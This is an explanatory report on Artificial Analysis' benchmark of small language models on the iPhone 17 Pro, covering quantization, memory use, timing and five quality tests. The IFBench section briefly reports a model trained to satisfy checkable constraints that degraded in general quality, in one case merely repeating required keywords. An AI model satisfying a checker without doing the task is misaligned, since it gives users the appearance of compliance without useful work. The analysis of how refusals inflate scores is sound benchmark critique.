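# The Artificial Analysis benchmark of small AI models on the iPhone 17 Pro

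## What was measured and who measured it

A language model usually runs in a data centre, and the user's phone only sends the question and displays the reply. Some models are now small enough to run on the phone itself, without a connection. The quality and speed of such a model's answers depend on the model, how heavily it has been compressed to fit, and the phone. Developers' published scores are a poor guide to performance on a phone. As the model developer Liquid AI pointed out in *Introducing Pipette* (2026), they commonly come from the uncompressed model on server hardware.

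On 24 August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, published *Intelligence at pocket scale*, a ranking of phone-sized models with speed and memory figures from Apple's iPhone 17 Pro. Two models, Nanbeige4.2-3B and LFM2.5-2.6B, tied for first place with an average score of 63 out of 100. On the phone, LFM2.5-2.6B handled a standard request in 8.0 seconds with 2.3 GB of memory, while Nanbeige4.2-3B took 21.4 seconds and used 4.0 GB.

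Those are launch results, and Artificial Analysis has kept adding models. *L'IA sur smartphone*, Rozier's French guide to the ranking, lists LFM3-1.7B in first place with 69 as of 30 November 2026.

### Who did what

Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company that describes itself as independent, ran the quality tests. It also tests much larger models, the cloud services that run them and the underlying chips. For phones, it assembled the Mobile Device Benchmark Set, five tests that cover calling outside tools (BFCL), following exact instructions (IFBench), recalling facts without inventing them (AA-Omniscience), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). A model's average score is the unweighted mean of its five scores.

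Liquid AI did the timing. It is a Boston company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the World Economic Forum's *Liquid AI* profile. It also makes models, including LFM2.5-2.6B. Its measuring system, Pipette, runs a model on a phone and records speed and memory use. Liquid AI released the code on the day the ranking came out. Artificial Analysis states on its live results page, *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, that it independently validated the measurement process.

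Artificial Analysis ran its five quality tests separately from the iPhone tests, on the same compressed files that a phone would load, and then set each file's score beside the phone's timings. LFM2.5-2.6B's score of 63 would therefore stay the same on another phone, but its time of 8.0 seconds and memory use of 2.3 GB are specific to the iPhone 17 Pro. Artificial Analysis scored 41 files, of which 33 ran successfully on the iPhone, so some files have a score but no timings.

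Artificial Analysis calls the scores "device-agnostic". This is a reasonable assumption because a slow or hot phone delays an answer without making it worse. However, Liquid AI's *Evaluation Methodology* lists the device among the things that can affect what a model writes, and the launch article includes no results from running the five tests on a phone, which would help check the assumption.

Pipette's website has a second set of quality scores, from Liquid AI's own runs of four tests, three of which are also in the Artificial Analysis set. Liquid AI calls the mean of these scores "average intelligence", which is a different number from the average score. The launch announcement names Nvidia H100 systems as the hardware, and the later *Pipette at a Glance* names an AMD MI325X system, so these scores, like the first set, did not come from phones.

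### One request, from prompt to answer

The end-to-end generation time in the ranking is the number of seconds a model takes to read a prompt of 1,024 tokens and write exactly 256. Software splits text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. A prompt of that size could be a long email exchange pasted into an app on the phone with a request for a summary, and the summary could be the 256 tokens the model writes.

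The model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, that its developer set in training. The "2.6B" in LFM2.5-2.6B means it has 2.6 billion of them. At 16 bits each, a common precision for released models, they would take up 5.2 GB. Quantization stores them less precisely. The simplest 4-bit format in Liquid AI's *Quantization* guide divides the weights into blocks of 32, rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, and stores one scale factor per block. The software multiplies the rounded values by the scale factor to approximate the original weights. At 4 bits each, 2.6 billion weights take up 1.3 GB, plus a little for the scale factors. The rounding can reduce accuracy, by an amount that varies with the model and the format. A build is one particular file, containing a given model at a given quantization.

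The benchmark uses llama.cpp, an open-source program, as its runtime, the software that loads a build and carries out the model's arithmetic on the device. The runtime also arranges the user's message according to the model's chat template, a fixed layout that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. The model was trained on conversations in that layout and may do badly without it.

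The work on the emails then has two phases, which Liquid AI's *Performance Methodology* separates at the first token of the answer. In the first, prefill, the runtime passes the 1,024 prompt tokens through the model, many at a time. It saves intermediate results for each token in the KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the emails for every token of the summary. In the second, decode, the model writes the summary one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

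Dividing the number of tokens by the speed gives an estimate of the time. Liquid AI's *Compare Pipette Results* gives the example of a device that reads 5,000 tokens per second and writes 80. It would take about 0.2 seconds to read a 1,024-token prompt and 1.25 seconds to write a 100-token answer. On the iPhone 17 Pro, Nanbeige4.2-3B has a measured writing speed of 14 tokens per second. At that rate, 256 tokens take about 18 seconds, so writing the output (decode) accounts for most of the model's 21.4-second total.

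The prompt and answer together make up the context. By the last word of the summary, the context holds 1,280 tokens, and the KV cache has grown with it. Artificial Analysis set the context limit, the most tokens the context may hold, at about 16,000 for the main quality scores, more than twelve times what the email request uses. The KV cache also helps explain why LFM2.5-2.6B occupies 2.3 GB rather than 1.3 GB. Liquid AI's *Glossary* defines peak memory as the highest reading during a run, which can include the weights, the KV cache and the runtime's working space.

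A short answer may be enough to summarize some emails, but for harder questions many of the models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The phone has to decode these steps at the usual speed, and they use up context. At 14 tokens per second, 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than three and a half minutes. The end-to-end generation time doesn't include this extra time, because it is based on 256 output tokens for every model, however many the model would write in practice. Where a model works both with and without reasoning, Artificial Analysis ranks the two settings separately, though at launch it had not yet run both for every model.

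Larger models are usually slower because most models use every weight to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so it can be faster than a smaller model. LFM2.5-8B-A1B has 8.5 billion weights and, by Liquid AI's count, uses 1.5 billion of them per token. On the iPhone it finished the standard request in 5.7 seconds, faster than LFM2.5-2.6B, which has less than a third as many weights. A mixture-of-experts model still needs a lot of memory, because it must keep all its weights available in case the next token uses different ones. On another phone, Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra, Liquid AI recorded peak memory use of 5.29 GiB (about 5.7 GB) for LFM2.5-8B-A1B.

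### Why phone-sized models have their own benchmark

Artificial Analysis already publishes a general index of model quality, and it gives four reasons for building a separate benchmark for phones. One is that small models fail nearly everything on the tests used to distinguish the largest models. GDPval-AA v2 and Terminal-Bench v2.1, for instance, consist of long tasks with many steps, which small models rarely finish, and models that all score close to zero can't be ranked. Scores on the phone tests are more spread out. LFM2.5-230M, which has 230 million weights, got 27, while the two leaders each got 63. Scores for recalling facts are still low, though. The best result at launch on that part of AA-Omniscience was 15%.

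Phone runtimes are also less mature than data-centre software, and a configuration fault can look like a weakness in the model. Artificial Analysis gives three examples, two of which concern tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to have an app do something, such as look up the weather. Some chat templates omit tool calls, so the model may continue a conversation with no record of the calls it has already made. Some parsers, the code that extracts tool calls from a reply, drop parallel calls, so a model that correctly requests the weather in both Paris and Rome in one reply may get only one result and lose the point.

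The third fault is harder to notice because it produces no warning. Certain server flags, the options set when starting the runtime, divide the context window among simultaneous requests. A server with room for 16,384 tokens and four simultaneous requests can give each request only 4,096. A model that needs 6,000 tokens then runs out of room on a question it could have solved, and Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* counts an answer that breaks off before its conclusion as wrong.

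Faults like these damage the quality scores on any hardware, and Artificial Analysis does not try to fix all of them. If llama.cpp cannot extract a working tool call from a model's reply, the model fails that task, on the grounds that it would fail in a real app too. That rule is fair for someone who plans to use llama.cpp, but the scores apply less well to other runtimes because, as Liquid AI warns, the same model can score differently on two runtimes.

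Timings also depend on the state of the phone. A phone slows its chip to limit heat, which engineers call throttling, and its speed varies with power mode and cooling. Liquid AI's *Device Conditions* lists background work and battery state as further factors, and advises readers to treat the figures as laboratory results rather than a record of everyday use. Operating systems also count memory in different ways. Comparing two phones can mislead even under laboratory conditions. According to Liquid AI's *Limitations and Future Directions*, the iPhone runs use the graphics processor, through Apple's Metal software, while the Android runs use only the main processor. Any gap between their results therefore reflects the whole setup, and Liquid AI recommends comparing models on the same device.

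The launch results come from the iPhone 17 Pro, which has Apple's A19 Pro chip. Notebookcheck's *Best smartphones to buy in January 2026* (2026) lists the phone with 12 GB of memory. The main and graphics processors share that memory, and the operating system and other apps also need part of it.

The remaining reason is that one model name covers many builds. Pipette launched with four builds of LFM2.5-2.6B alone, ranging from about 4 to 8 bits per weight. Some builds come from the model's developer and others from third parties, who are not equally open about how they made them. Liquid AI's *Coverage and Selection* gives priority to the developer's own file and otherwise uses a public conversion, usually by a group named unsloth. Artificial Analysis and Liquid AI worked from the same builds, all at 4 bits or smaller, to keep quality and speed comparable. A model's score in this benchmark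 can therefore differ from its score elsewhere on Artificial Analysis' site. For example, a score for Qwen3.5 9B at full precision applies to a file that this phone could not hold, because nine billion weights take up 18 GB at 16 bits.

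## Choosing which models and builds fit in the phone's memory

A model qualifies for the ranking if it fits in 8 GB of memory after quantization, together with a KV cache for a context of 8K tokens. Artificial Analysis counts the cache because the phone has to hold it alongside the weights. It regards 8K as a generous allowance for everyday tasks, in which the prompt also carries instructions and descriptions of the tools the model may call. (The quality tests allow twice that context.)

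Whether a model qualifies depends largely on its weight format. At 16 bits per weight, 8 GB holds four billion weights, with no room left for the cache, while at the roughly 4.9 bits of the format that Artificial Analysis chose, it holds about 13 billion. Models that meet the rule are small enough in theory, but eight of the 41 builds that Artificial Analysis scored did not run successfully on the iPhone 17 Pro.

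### What Q4_K_M does to the weights

The scored builds are GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp loads, quantized to Q4_K_M or smaller. "Q4" stands for 4 bits, "K" for a family of formats known as k-quants, and "M" for the medium version. A k-quant mixes precisions, giving most weights 4 bits and some of the model's matrices more. According to ai-hpc's *Lecture 2*, a lesson on compressing the model Qwen3-4B, k-quants use 6 bits for the matrices that produce the information each token passes on to later tokens, and for those that produce the final output of each feed-forward layer. Liquid AI says this mixing is why Q4_K_M has better quality than Q4_0, the simplest 4-bit format.

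With the extra bits and the scale factors, the Q4_K_M build of LFM2.5-2.6B averages about 4.9 bits per weight, so this "4-bit" file is over a fifth larger than its name suggests. The figure comes from *LFM2.5-2.6B-GGUF*, a set of six builds that KikoCis, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, made and tested in August 2026.

Two Q4_K_M files of the same model can also differ. KikoCis first ran sample text in 16 languages through the model to find the weights that most affect its output, and the quantization software then preserved those more accurately. In *LiquidAI_LFM2.5-2.6B-GGUF*, bartowski did the same with different text. The two files are almost the same size, 1.674 and 1.68 GB, but their rounded weights will not be identical. Anyone repeating the benchmark therefore needs the same file and can't rely on the format name to identify it.

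Artificial Analysis set the 4-bit ceiling because people realistically run small models on phones at this precision. Bartowski, Mintlify and the *GGUF quantization guide* support the choice, as all three recommend Q4_K_M to most users. Liquid AI, however, tells app developers to start with Q4_0 on phones and to use Q4_K_M on capable devices for slightly better quality. One reason it gives is that llama.cpp rearranges Q4_0 weights to suit Arm processors. That should matter less in the benchmark, which runs on the iPhone's graphics processor.

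### Working out how much memory a build needs

Two formulas give most of the answer:

Weights in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

KV cache in bytes = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per value

The 2 is there because an attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, saves two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. The model uses the key to judge how relevant that token is to a later one, and the value is the information the later token takes from it. Each list is divided into equal parts called heads, and the head size is how many numbers each part holds.

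LFM2.5-2.6B is a good example because KikoCis gives most of its configuration. The 16-bit file is 5.403 GB at two bytes per weight, so the model has 2.70 billion weights, slightly more than the 2.6 billion in its name. Multiplying that count by 4.9 bits per weight and dividing by 8 bits per byte gives 1.65 GB, close to the actual 1.674 GB.

The KV cache is unusually small because only 8 of the model's 30 layers use attention. The other 22 use short convolutions, which mix each token with a few of its neighbours and add nothing to the cache. KikoCis puts the cache at about 16 KB per token with two-byte values, which implies that the number of key-value heads times the head size is 512 (eight heads of 64, for example). For 4,096 tokens, the formula gives 2 × 8 × 512 × 4,096 × 2, or 67 million bytes, just under 0.07 GB. At the entry rule's 8K tokens, the cache takes up 0.13 GB. It would take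 up 0.5 GB if all 30 layers used attention.

At a 4K context, the weights and cache add up to 1.74 GB, but the measured peak on the iPhone was 2.3 GB, so the formulas leave out almost a quarter of the total. According to Liquid AI, peak memory can also include the convolution layers' state, the temporary results of each calculation and the runtime's buffers. On Apple devices, the counter also covers the rest of the app's process. The sum of weights and cache is therefore best treated as a minimum.

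For some models the gap is much larger. If Nanbeige4.2-3B has the three billion weights its name suggests, they need about 1.8 GB at 4.9 bits each, yet its peak was 4.0 GB. A bigger KV cache or weights not counted in the name could explain the difference. Someone choosing between the two joint leaders by their names would expect similar memory use, but Nanbeige4.2-3B needs 1.7 GB more.

Artificial Analysis lists peak memory at 4K context as 0.4 GB for the lightest build that ran and 6.9 GB each for Ornith-1.0-9B and Qwen3.5 9B.

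For a mixture-of-experts model, the first formula uses the total number of weights. LFM2.5-8B-A1B has 8.5 billion weights, which take up about 5.2 GB at 4.9 bits each. The 1.5 billion it uses for any one token would need only 0.9 GB. Liquid AI recorded a peak of 5.7 GB on the Galaxy S26 Ultra, which is consistent with the estimate from total weights. The model is fast, but it needs roughly two and a half times as much memory as LFM2.5-2.6B. This ratio is approximate because it compares a reading from an Android phone with one from an iPhone.

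### How Pipette records peak memory

On the iPhone, Pipette's app loads the model, processes the prompt, generates one token and reports the highest memory reading. It does this only once, so the result has no standard deviation. Liquid AI's *Peak Memory* explains that software keeps memory from earlier runs in the same process, so a second reading would depend on the first. The app doesn't wait for the phone to cool down, because this test measures capacity and not speed. The reading already includes memory used by the graphics processor.

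According to Liquid AI's launch announcement, memory and timing runs both used a discarded warm-up and five repetitions. The more detailed methodology limits the repetitions to timing runs, and is presumably the one to follow when repeating the memory test.

On most other platforms, Liquid AI first runs the workload once and discards the reading, so the peak memory figure excludes the one-time preparation of processor code. The iPhone app skips this step, so its figures may somewhat overstate the memory used by a model that has been running for a while.

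The memory figures may be low for an app that allows long conversations, because Pipette makes the context window only as large as the test needs, rounded up to a multiple of 256 tokens. An app that reserved 16K tokens of context for LFM2.5-2.6B would need another 0.2 GB, and a model with more attention layers could need much more. Liquid AI's public iPhone results stop at prompts of 4,096 tokens, so there is no published iPhone measurement at the entry rule's 8K context.

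When memory runs short, an operating system may move some data from memory into swap, a slower reserve area. Liquid AI excludes runs that use swap because, it says, they reflect the phone's shortage of memory rather than the model. But according to Liquid AI's *Result Publication Methodology*, only the Android test can detect swap. If swapping occurred on the iPhone, it would most likely affect the largest models, and their results would not show it.

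### How much of the 12 GB one app can use

A 6.9 GB model leaves 5.1 GB of the iPhone 17 Pro's memory for the operating system and every other app, which Artificial Analysis calls limited room. The memory limit iOS places on each app is probably the tighter constraint. Apple's *Reducing your app's memory use* says that iOS terminates an app that exceeds its limit, and that a user with the app open sees it disappear.

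Apple doesn't give a number for the most memory an app can use. The limit depends on the device, can change while the app is running and may differ from the physical memory, according to Apple's *os_proc_available_memory*, which documents the function developers use to check how much is left. Even when an app stays within its limit, the system may have to close other apps to make room. Developers can request a higher limit by adding an entitlement, a declared permission, to their app. Apple grants the increase only on some device models and tells developers to make sure their app works without it.

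In the Apple forum thread *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB*, one developer reports a ceiling of about 6,144 MB on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with 12 GB, even with the entitlement, and the same ceiling on an iPhone 16 Pro Max with 8 GB. If these are megabytes of 1,024 kilobytes, as the round figure of 6 × 1,024 suggests, the ceiling is 6.4 GB in decimal units, less than the 6.9 GB of the two 9B models. A further entitlement, meant for debugging, raised the ceiling to 6,656 MB, or almost 7.0 GB.

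Yet both 9B models ran on Liquid AI's iPhone 17 Pro. The test app may use the debugging entitlement, in which case the models would only just fit. Or Pipette's counter may include memory that iOS doesn't count towards the limit. The runtime can map a model file into memory and reread parts of it from storage when needed, while Apple's limit applies to data that has to stay in memory. These laboratory runs therefore don't show that an app from the App Store could load a 9B model.

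Smaller models can also reach the memory limit. The same developer tested a version of Gemma 4 that handles images, video and sound. Once loaded, it took up 4.4 GB, which left about 1.7 GB for processing. The full test finished only after the developer cut a graphics buffer from 512 MB to 64 MB.

Developers have reported similar problems in other setups. In *Metal recommendedMaxWorkingSetSize vs actual RAM on iPhone (LLM load fails)*, a developer couldn't load a 7.32 GB build of Llama-2-13B in llama.cpp on an iPhone Air, which also has 12 GB, even though the phone's graphics software recommended a maximum of 8,192 MB. Models with 7 and 8 billion weights did run. *WebKit.WebContent killed by jetsam (memorystatus ActiveHard 2048 MB limit)* describes an iPhone 17 Pro on which iOS ended the process behind a web page at 2,048 MB, with plenty of memory free. The higher-limit entitlement didn't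 help because it applies only to the developer's own app. A model running inside a web page would presumably face the same limit, which is below even the 2.3 GB of LFM2.5-2.6B. These are individual reports, but they give app developers good reason to test a large build on the phone itself before settling on it.

The standard iPhone 17 has only 8 GB of memory, so the largest build the entry rule allows would need all of it. *iPhone 17's 8GB Limit Costs It These Two Siri AI Features* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that Apple's most advanced on-device model requires 12 GB, which rules out the standard iPhone 17.

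Artificial Analysis marks builds that failed on the iPhone with a different colour or pattern in its charts. Their quality scores are still valid because they don't depend on the phone. According to the live results page, a missing timing can mean that the model didn't fit in memory or that it exceeded the time limit. Each failure applies only to one build in one runtime, so a smaller build of the same model might run.

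### Whether one precision is fair to every model

The 4-bit limit causes some loss of quality. To measure the loss, KikoCis ran the 16-bit original of LFM2.5-2.6B and each compressed build over about 8,200 tokens of Wikipedia text. At every position, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. KL divergence measures how far the build's probabilities (q) are from the original's (p). It is the sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over all possible tokens, averaged over the text, and is zero when the two agree exactly. KikoCis also counted how often the build and the original ranked the same token first, and gave every build 60 short tasks in calling tools, following instructions and answering in the right language.

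| Format | Bits per weight | File size | KL divergence | Same first choice | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16 | 5.403 GB | 0 | 99.99% | 59 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 2.875 GB | 0.001 | 98.2% | 58 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 | 2.222 GB | 0.011 | 95.1% | 58 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 | 1.940 GB | 0.032 | 91.4% | 59 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 1.674 GB | 0.111 | 84.4% | 57 |
| IQ4_XS | 4.5 | 1.518 GB | 0.143 | 81.8% | 58 |
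| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 1.367 GB | 0.317 | 74.7% | 57 |

The Q4_K_M build's top-ranked token differs from the original model's nearly one time in six, but the build passes only two fewer tasks. Many of these differences may only be in wording. The tasks are also too few and too easy to separate the builds, since Q3_K_M passes as many as Q4_K_M. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, was unhelpful because Q4_K_M scored better than the original it was made from. KikoCis advises against using it to choose a build.

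The loss is clearer on harder tests. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5 Q4_0* (August 2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit builds of four of the company's models on seven benchmarks, including three that Artificial Analysis also uses. The published percentages imply that ordinary Q4_0 builds lost more of the 16-bit average on the two smallest models (about 10% at 230 million weights and 13% at 350 million) than on the two larger ones (about 8% at 1.2 billion and 7% at 2.6 billion). Q4_0 is the weakest of the 4-bit formats, so Q4_K_M should lose less.

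Liquid AI then trained the Q4_0 builds to imitate the full-precision models, a method called quantization-aware distillation. This recovered 48% to 73% of the loss and brought all four to about 97% of their 16-bit averages, ahead of Q4_K_M. These are the developer's results for its own models, but they raise a question of fairness, because a retrained Q4_0 file satisfies the "Q4_K_M or smaller" rule. A developer with the means to retrain can therefore gain an advantage over one that relies on volunteers to convert its models. That seems acceptable in a ranking of files that users can download, as long as readers don't treat the scores as a comparison of the original models.

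The ceiling is harder to justify for small models that leave memory to spare. It excludes a Q8_0 build of LFM2.5-2.6B, a 2.9 GB file that would stay much closer to the original model. If that build needed the same additional memory as the Q4_K_M build, it would peak at about 3.5 GB, still less than Nanbeige4.2-3B uses at 4 bits.

Large models can use lower precision to fit, because the rule sets no minimum. A model with 27 billion weights would need about 16.5 GB at Q4_K_M. Pipette launched with four such models in much smaller formats. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B use IQ1_M, which takes 1.75 bits per weight, or about 5.9 GB per model. Bonsai-27B uses Q1_0, listed at 1 bit, or about 3.4 GB. Ternary-Bonsai-27B, whose weights take only three values, uses a 2.25-bit format and needs about 7.6 GB, which leaves 0.4 GB for the cache under the entry rule. Liquid AI runs the two Bonsai models on PrismML's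 modified version of llama.cpp, so they differ from the rest in runtime as well as precision.

The loss of quality at 1 or 2 bits is hard to predict from the measurements above. KikoCis' builds get worse quickly below Q4_K_M, but they go no lower than Q3_K_M, and a model ten times the size may lose less quality from rounding, so the only safe way to judge a particular file is by scores for that file.

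Artificial Analysis plans to compare models by memory footprint instead of at a single quantization, so that a heavily compressed large model can be compared fairly with a high-precision small one. It will have to decide how to measure the footprint. File size would understate the memory needed by a model like Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose peak use is far above what its weights seem to need, while peak memory depends on the context length and the phone.

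## Scoring the models on five tests

Artificial Analysis runs each qualifying build through five tests, using llama.cpp but not the phone. The five count equally towards the average score, but BFCL and AA-Omniscience are themselves averages of smaller parts, which gives these weights:

| Component | Questions or tasks | Attempts at each | Share of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL: choosing a function | 200 | 5 | 6.7% |
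| BFCL: tasks over several turns | 200 | 5 | 6.7% |
| BFCL: no suitable function | 240 | 5 | 6.7% |
| IFBench | 294 | 5 | 20% |
| AA-Omniscience: accuracy | 6,000 | 1 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience: non-hallucination | the same 6,000 | 1 | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5 | 20% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 5 | 20% |

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. On tests with five attempts per problem, the score is the share of all attempts that succeed, so a model that solves a problem three times out of five earns 0.6 for it. AA-Omniscience has enough questions for a single pass to give a stable score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, repeated the test ten times on a sample of models and found almost no change in the overall score.

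Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which covers the company's tests of larger models, sets it at 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. The phone methodology doesn't specify a temperature, so anyone trying to reproduce the scores would have to start from these values.

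### Calling tools

BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In the simplest category, the model receives a request and descriptions of several functions, and must call the right function with the right arguments. Arguments are the details a function needs, such as a city and a date for a weather forecast. A program compares the call with the expected one. The multi-turn tasks spread the work over a conversation. For example, the model might create a folder, move a file into it and then search the file. The score depends on both the sequence of calls and the resulting state.

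The other 240 tasks offer no suitable function. In an example from EvalScope, a toolkit for running such tests, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres. The correct response is to make no call. On a phone, an unnecessary call could send a message or change a setting.

Artificial Analysis tests only native function calling because apps typically use it. In this mode, the app passes the functions through a dedicated interface and the runtime extracts the model's calls. BFCL also has a mode that puts the functions in the prompt as text and searches the reply for calls.

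Under the rule against recovering calls that llama.cpp can't extract, a garbled call fails any of the 400 tasks that need a call. But it could pass any of the 240 tasks that need none, because the runtime finds no call in the reply.

Qwen3.5 9B (Non-reasoning) had the best BFCL score at launch, 77%. Nanbeige4.2-3B got 76% with about a third as many weights.

The full BFCL covers much more, and EvalScope lists categories for making several calls at once and for conversations in which a function or a necessary detail is missing. Artificial Analysis chose the tasks it considered meaningful for small models, but the ones with missing details would have suited a phone benchmark. People sometimes ask for an alarm without giving a time, and a good assistant would ask what time to set.

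### Following instructions

IFBench measures whether a model follows precise instructions. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues took real requests from chat logs and added one or two constraints that a short program can check (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). The 58 types of constraint include writing two statements for every question and using only words whose length is a prime number. Some items need no separate request. In one, the model must count from 10 to 50 but print only the multiples of 7, so the reply should contain 14, 21, 28, 35, 42 and 49.

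A reply passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt, but the program also checks versions of the reply without the first or last line, or without asterisks, so a friendly opening sentence doesn't make a correct answer fail. Liquid AI's *IFBench* counts eight permitted versions.

LFM2.5-2.6B scored 59%, the highest score of the models that ran on the iPhone. When Pyatkin and colleagues introduced the test, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time, scored below 50%. But developers can train for this kind of test. The same researchers released 29 more constraints for training, and their method brought a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to about 54%.

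The program checks only the constraints, so a useless reply can pass. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of the Tülu 3 model to satisfy constraints, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In an extreme case, a model asked to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices just repeated the keywords that the prompt required.

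### Recalling facts

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' own test, covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The answers are short and exact, and Jackson and colleagues made the questions hard enough that only an expert should be able to answer them. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

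The model has no search tool, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second language model grades the replies. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required precision, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits uncertainty and gives no value counts as not attempted. Two formulas turn these grades into scores:

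Accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

Non-hallucination = 1 − incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The bracket in the second formula contains every question the model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 600 of the 6,000 questions correctly and 1,080 incorrectly, and declines the other 4,320. Its accuracy is 10% and its non-hallucination is 1 − 1,080 ÷ 5,400, or 80%, so its test score is 45%. If it guessed at those 4,320 and got 216 right, its accuracy would rise to 13.6%, but all its other guesses would be wrong, so its non-hallucination would drop to zero and its test score to 6.8%.

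Ornith-1.0-9B had the best accuracy at launch, 15%. The top accuracy on the results page for Artificial Analysis' wider testing, *AA-Omniscience*, is 67%, from the much larger Claude Fable 5.1. The phone-sized models differ far more in how often they guess than in accuracy. LFM2.5-2.6B scored 79% for non-hallucination and Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 33%, while the two settings of Qwen3.5 9B scored 24% and 1%.

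Artificial Analysis has used a revised set of 3,000 questions in its main index since October 2026, so the main index scores are not comparable with the phone scores. The grader has also changed since the test came out. For grading, the phone methodology refers readers to the main index, which now uses GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Science and mathematics

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. It includes only questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The model can reason at length but must end with a line such as "Answer: C". A program looks for the last answer in that form, so the model can correct itself along the way.

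Random guessing on GPQA would score about 25%. Artificial Analysis reports 65% accuracy for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Qwen3.5 9B (Non-reasoning) had the best phone-set score at launch, 79%, and Nanbeige4.2-3B came sixth with 67%.

MATH-500 is a set of high-school competition problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one that asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n must divide 24 and can therefore be 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24. The model works step by step and puts its answer in a box. Grading software first checks whether the answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer, and a language model decides the unclear cases.

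On MATH-500, Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 96%, the third-best result, and LFM2.5-2.6B scored more than 90%. The top scores are so close to 100% that the test barely distinguishes the leading models.

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so its scores are imprecise. If the questions were a random sample of similar ones, a score of 67% would have a standard error of up to 3.3 points, which is equivalent to almost 0.7 points of the average score. Repeated attempts reduce the random variation in a model's answers to each question, but not the uncertainty from which questions are in the test. The other tests add their own uncertainty. The top four models at launch scored 63, 63, 62 and 61, which is too close to rank them with confidence.

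### How much the score rewards declining to answer

Non-hallucination makes up half the score on one of the five tests, so it accounts for a tenth of the average. The two calculations below follow from Artificial Analysis's scoring rules and published results, but are not its own.

LFM2.5-2.6B leads Nanbeige4.2-3B by 46 points on non-hallucination (79% against 33%). Non-hallucination makes up a tenth of the average, so this lead adds 4.6 points to LFM2.5-2.6B's average. With Nanbeige4.2-3B's non-hallucination score, LFM2.5-2.6B would have averaged about 58 instead of the 63 that tied it for first place. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that Nanbeige4.2-3B, Ornith-1.0-9B and the reasoning version of Qwen3.5 9B would overtake LFM2.5-2.6B if only the other four tests counted.

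The second calculation is for a hypothetical model that declines every request. It never gives a wrong answer, so its non-hallucination rate is 100% and its accuracy is zero. That gives it 50% on AA-Omniscience, which adds 10 points to its overall average. It also passes the 240 BFCL tasks that have no suitable function, a third of that test, for another 6.7 points. If it instead guessed at random on GPQA Diamond, it would gain about 5 more. A model with no ability could therefore score nearly 22, about 5 points below LFM2.5-230M's 27.

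The test's launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), makes the general argument for rewarding refusals. If wrong answers carry no penalty, developers have an incentive to train models that attempt every question. A failed attempt can be useful when writing code, but a made-up fact never is. Artificial Analysis adds that nobody expects a small model on a phone to know many obscure facts, but users need to trust it not to answer or act when it doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that models with little knowledge but few hallucinations may suit apps with search tools, because they can use search for the questions they can't answer.

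The two formulas also create a sensible incentive, because a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The size of the reward for declining to answer is harder to defend. The non-hallucination score doesn't separate a model that declines only when it lacks the answer from one that declines by default. Accuracy should penalize declining by default, but the penalty is small because the best model, Ornith-1.0-9B, answers only 15% of the questions correctly. That accuracy adds 1.5 points to its average, while a model that declined every question would get 10 points for non-hallucination. To beat that model on AA-Omniscience, Ornith-1.0-9B would need a non-hallucination score above 85%.

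Jackson and colleagues recognized a similar weakness in their original index, which subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones. A model that declined every question would have come fourth among the 36 they tested. They thought this unlikely in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. But Artificial Analysis has since listed a hallucination rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), compared with 12% for the next-lowest model. That figure comes from the company's wider testing, not from the phone build. If the phone build behaves the same way, almost 10 points of its average come from not giving wrong answers.

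The test's instructions also invite the model to say it doesn't know. An app without such an instruction may get more guesses than the score suggests.

Artificial Analysis no longer weights accuracy and non-hallucination equally in its main index. Version 4 gave each 6.25%, VentureBeat reported. Since June 2026, accuracy has had twice the weight of non-hallucination, which now makes up 5% of the index. The phone set, launched two months later, gives non-hallucination 10%. If the phone set used the two-to-one split, LFM2.5-2.6B's advantage would shrink from 4.6 points to 3.1, and Nanbeige4.2-3B would probably lead by a point or two.

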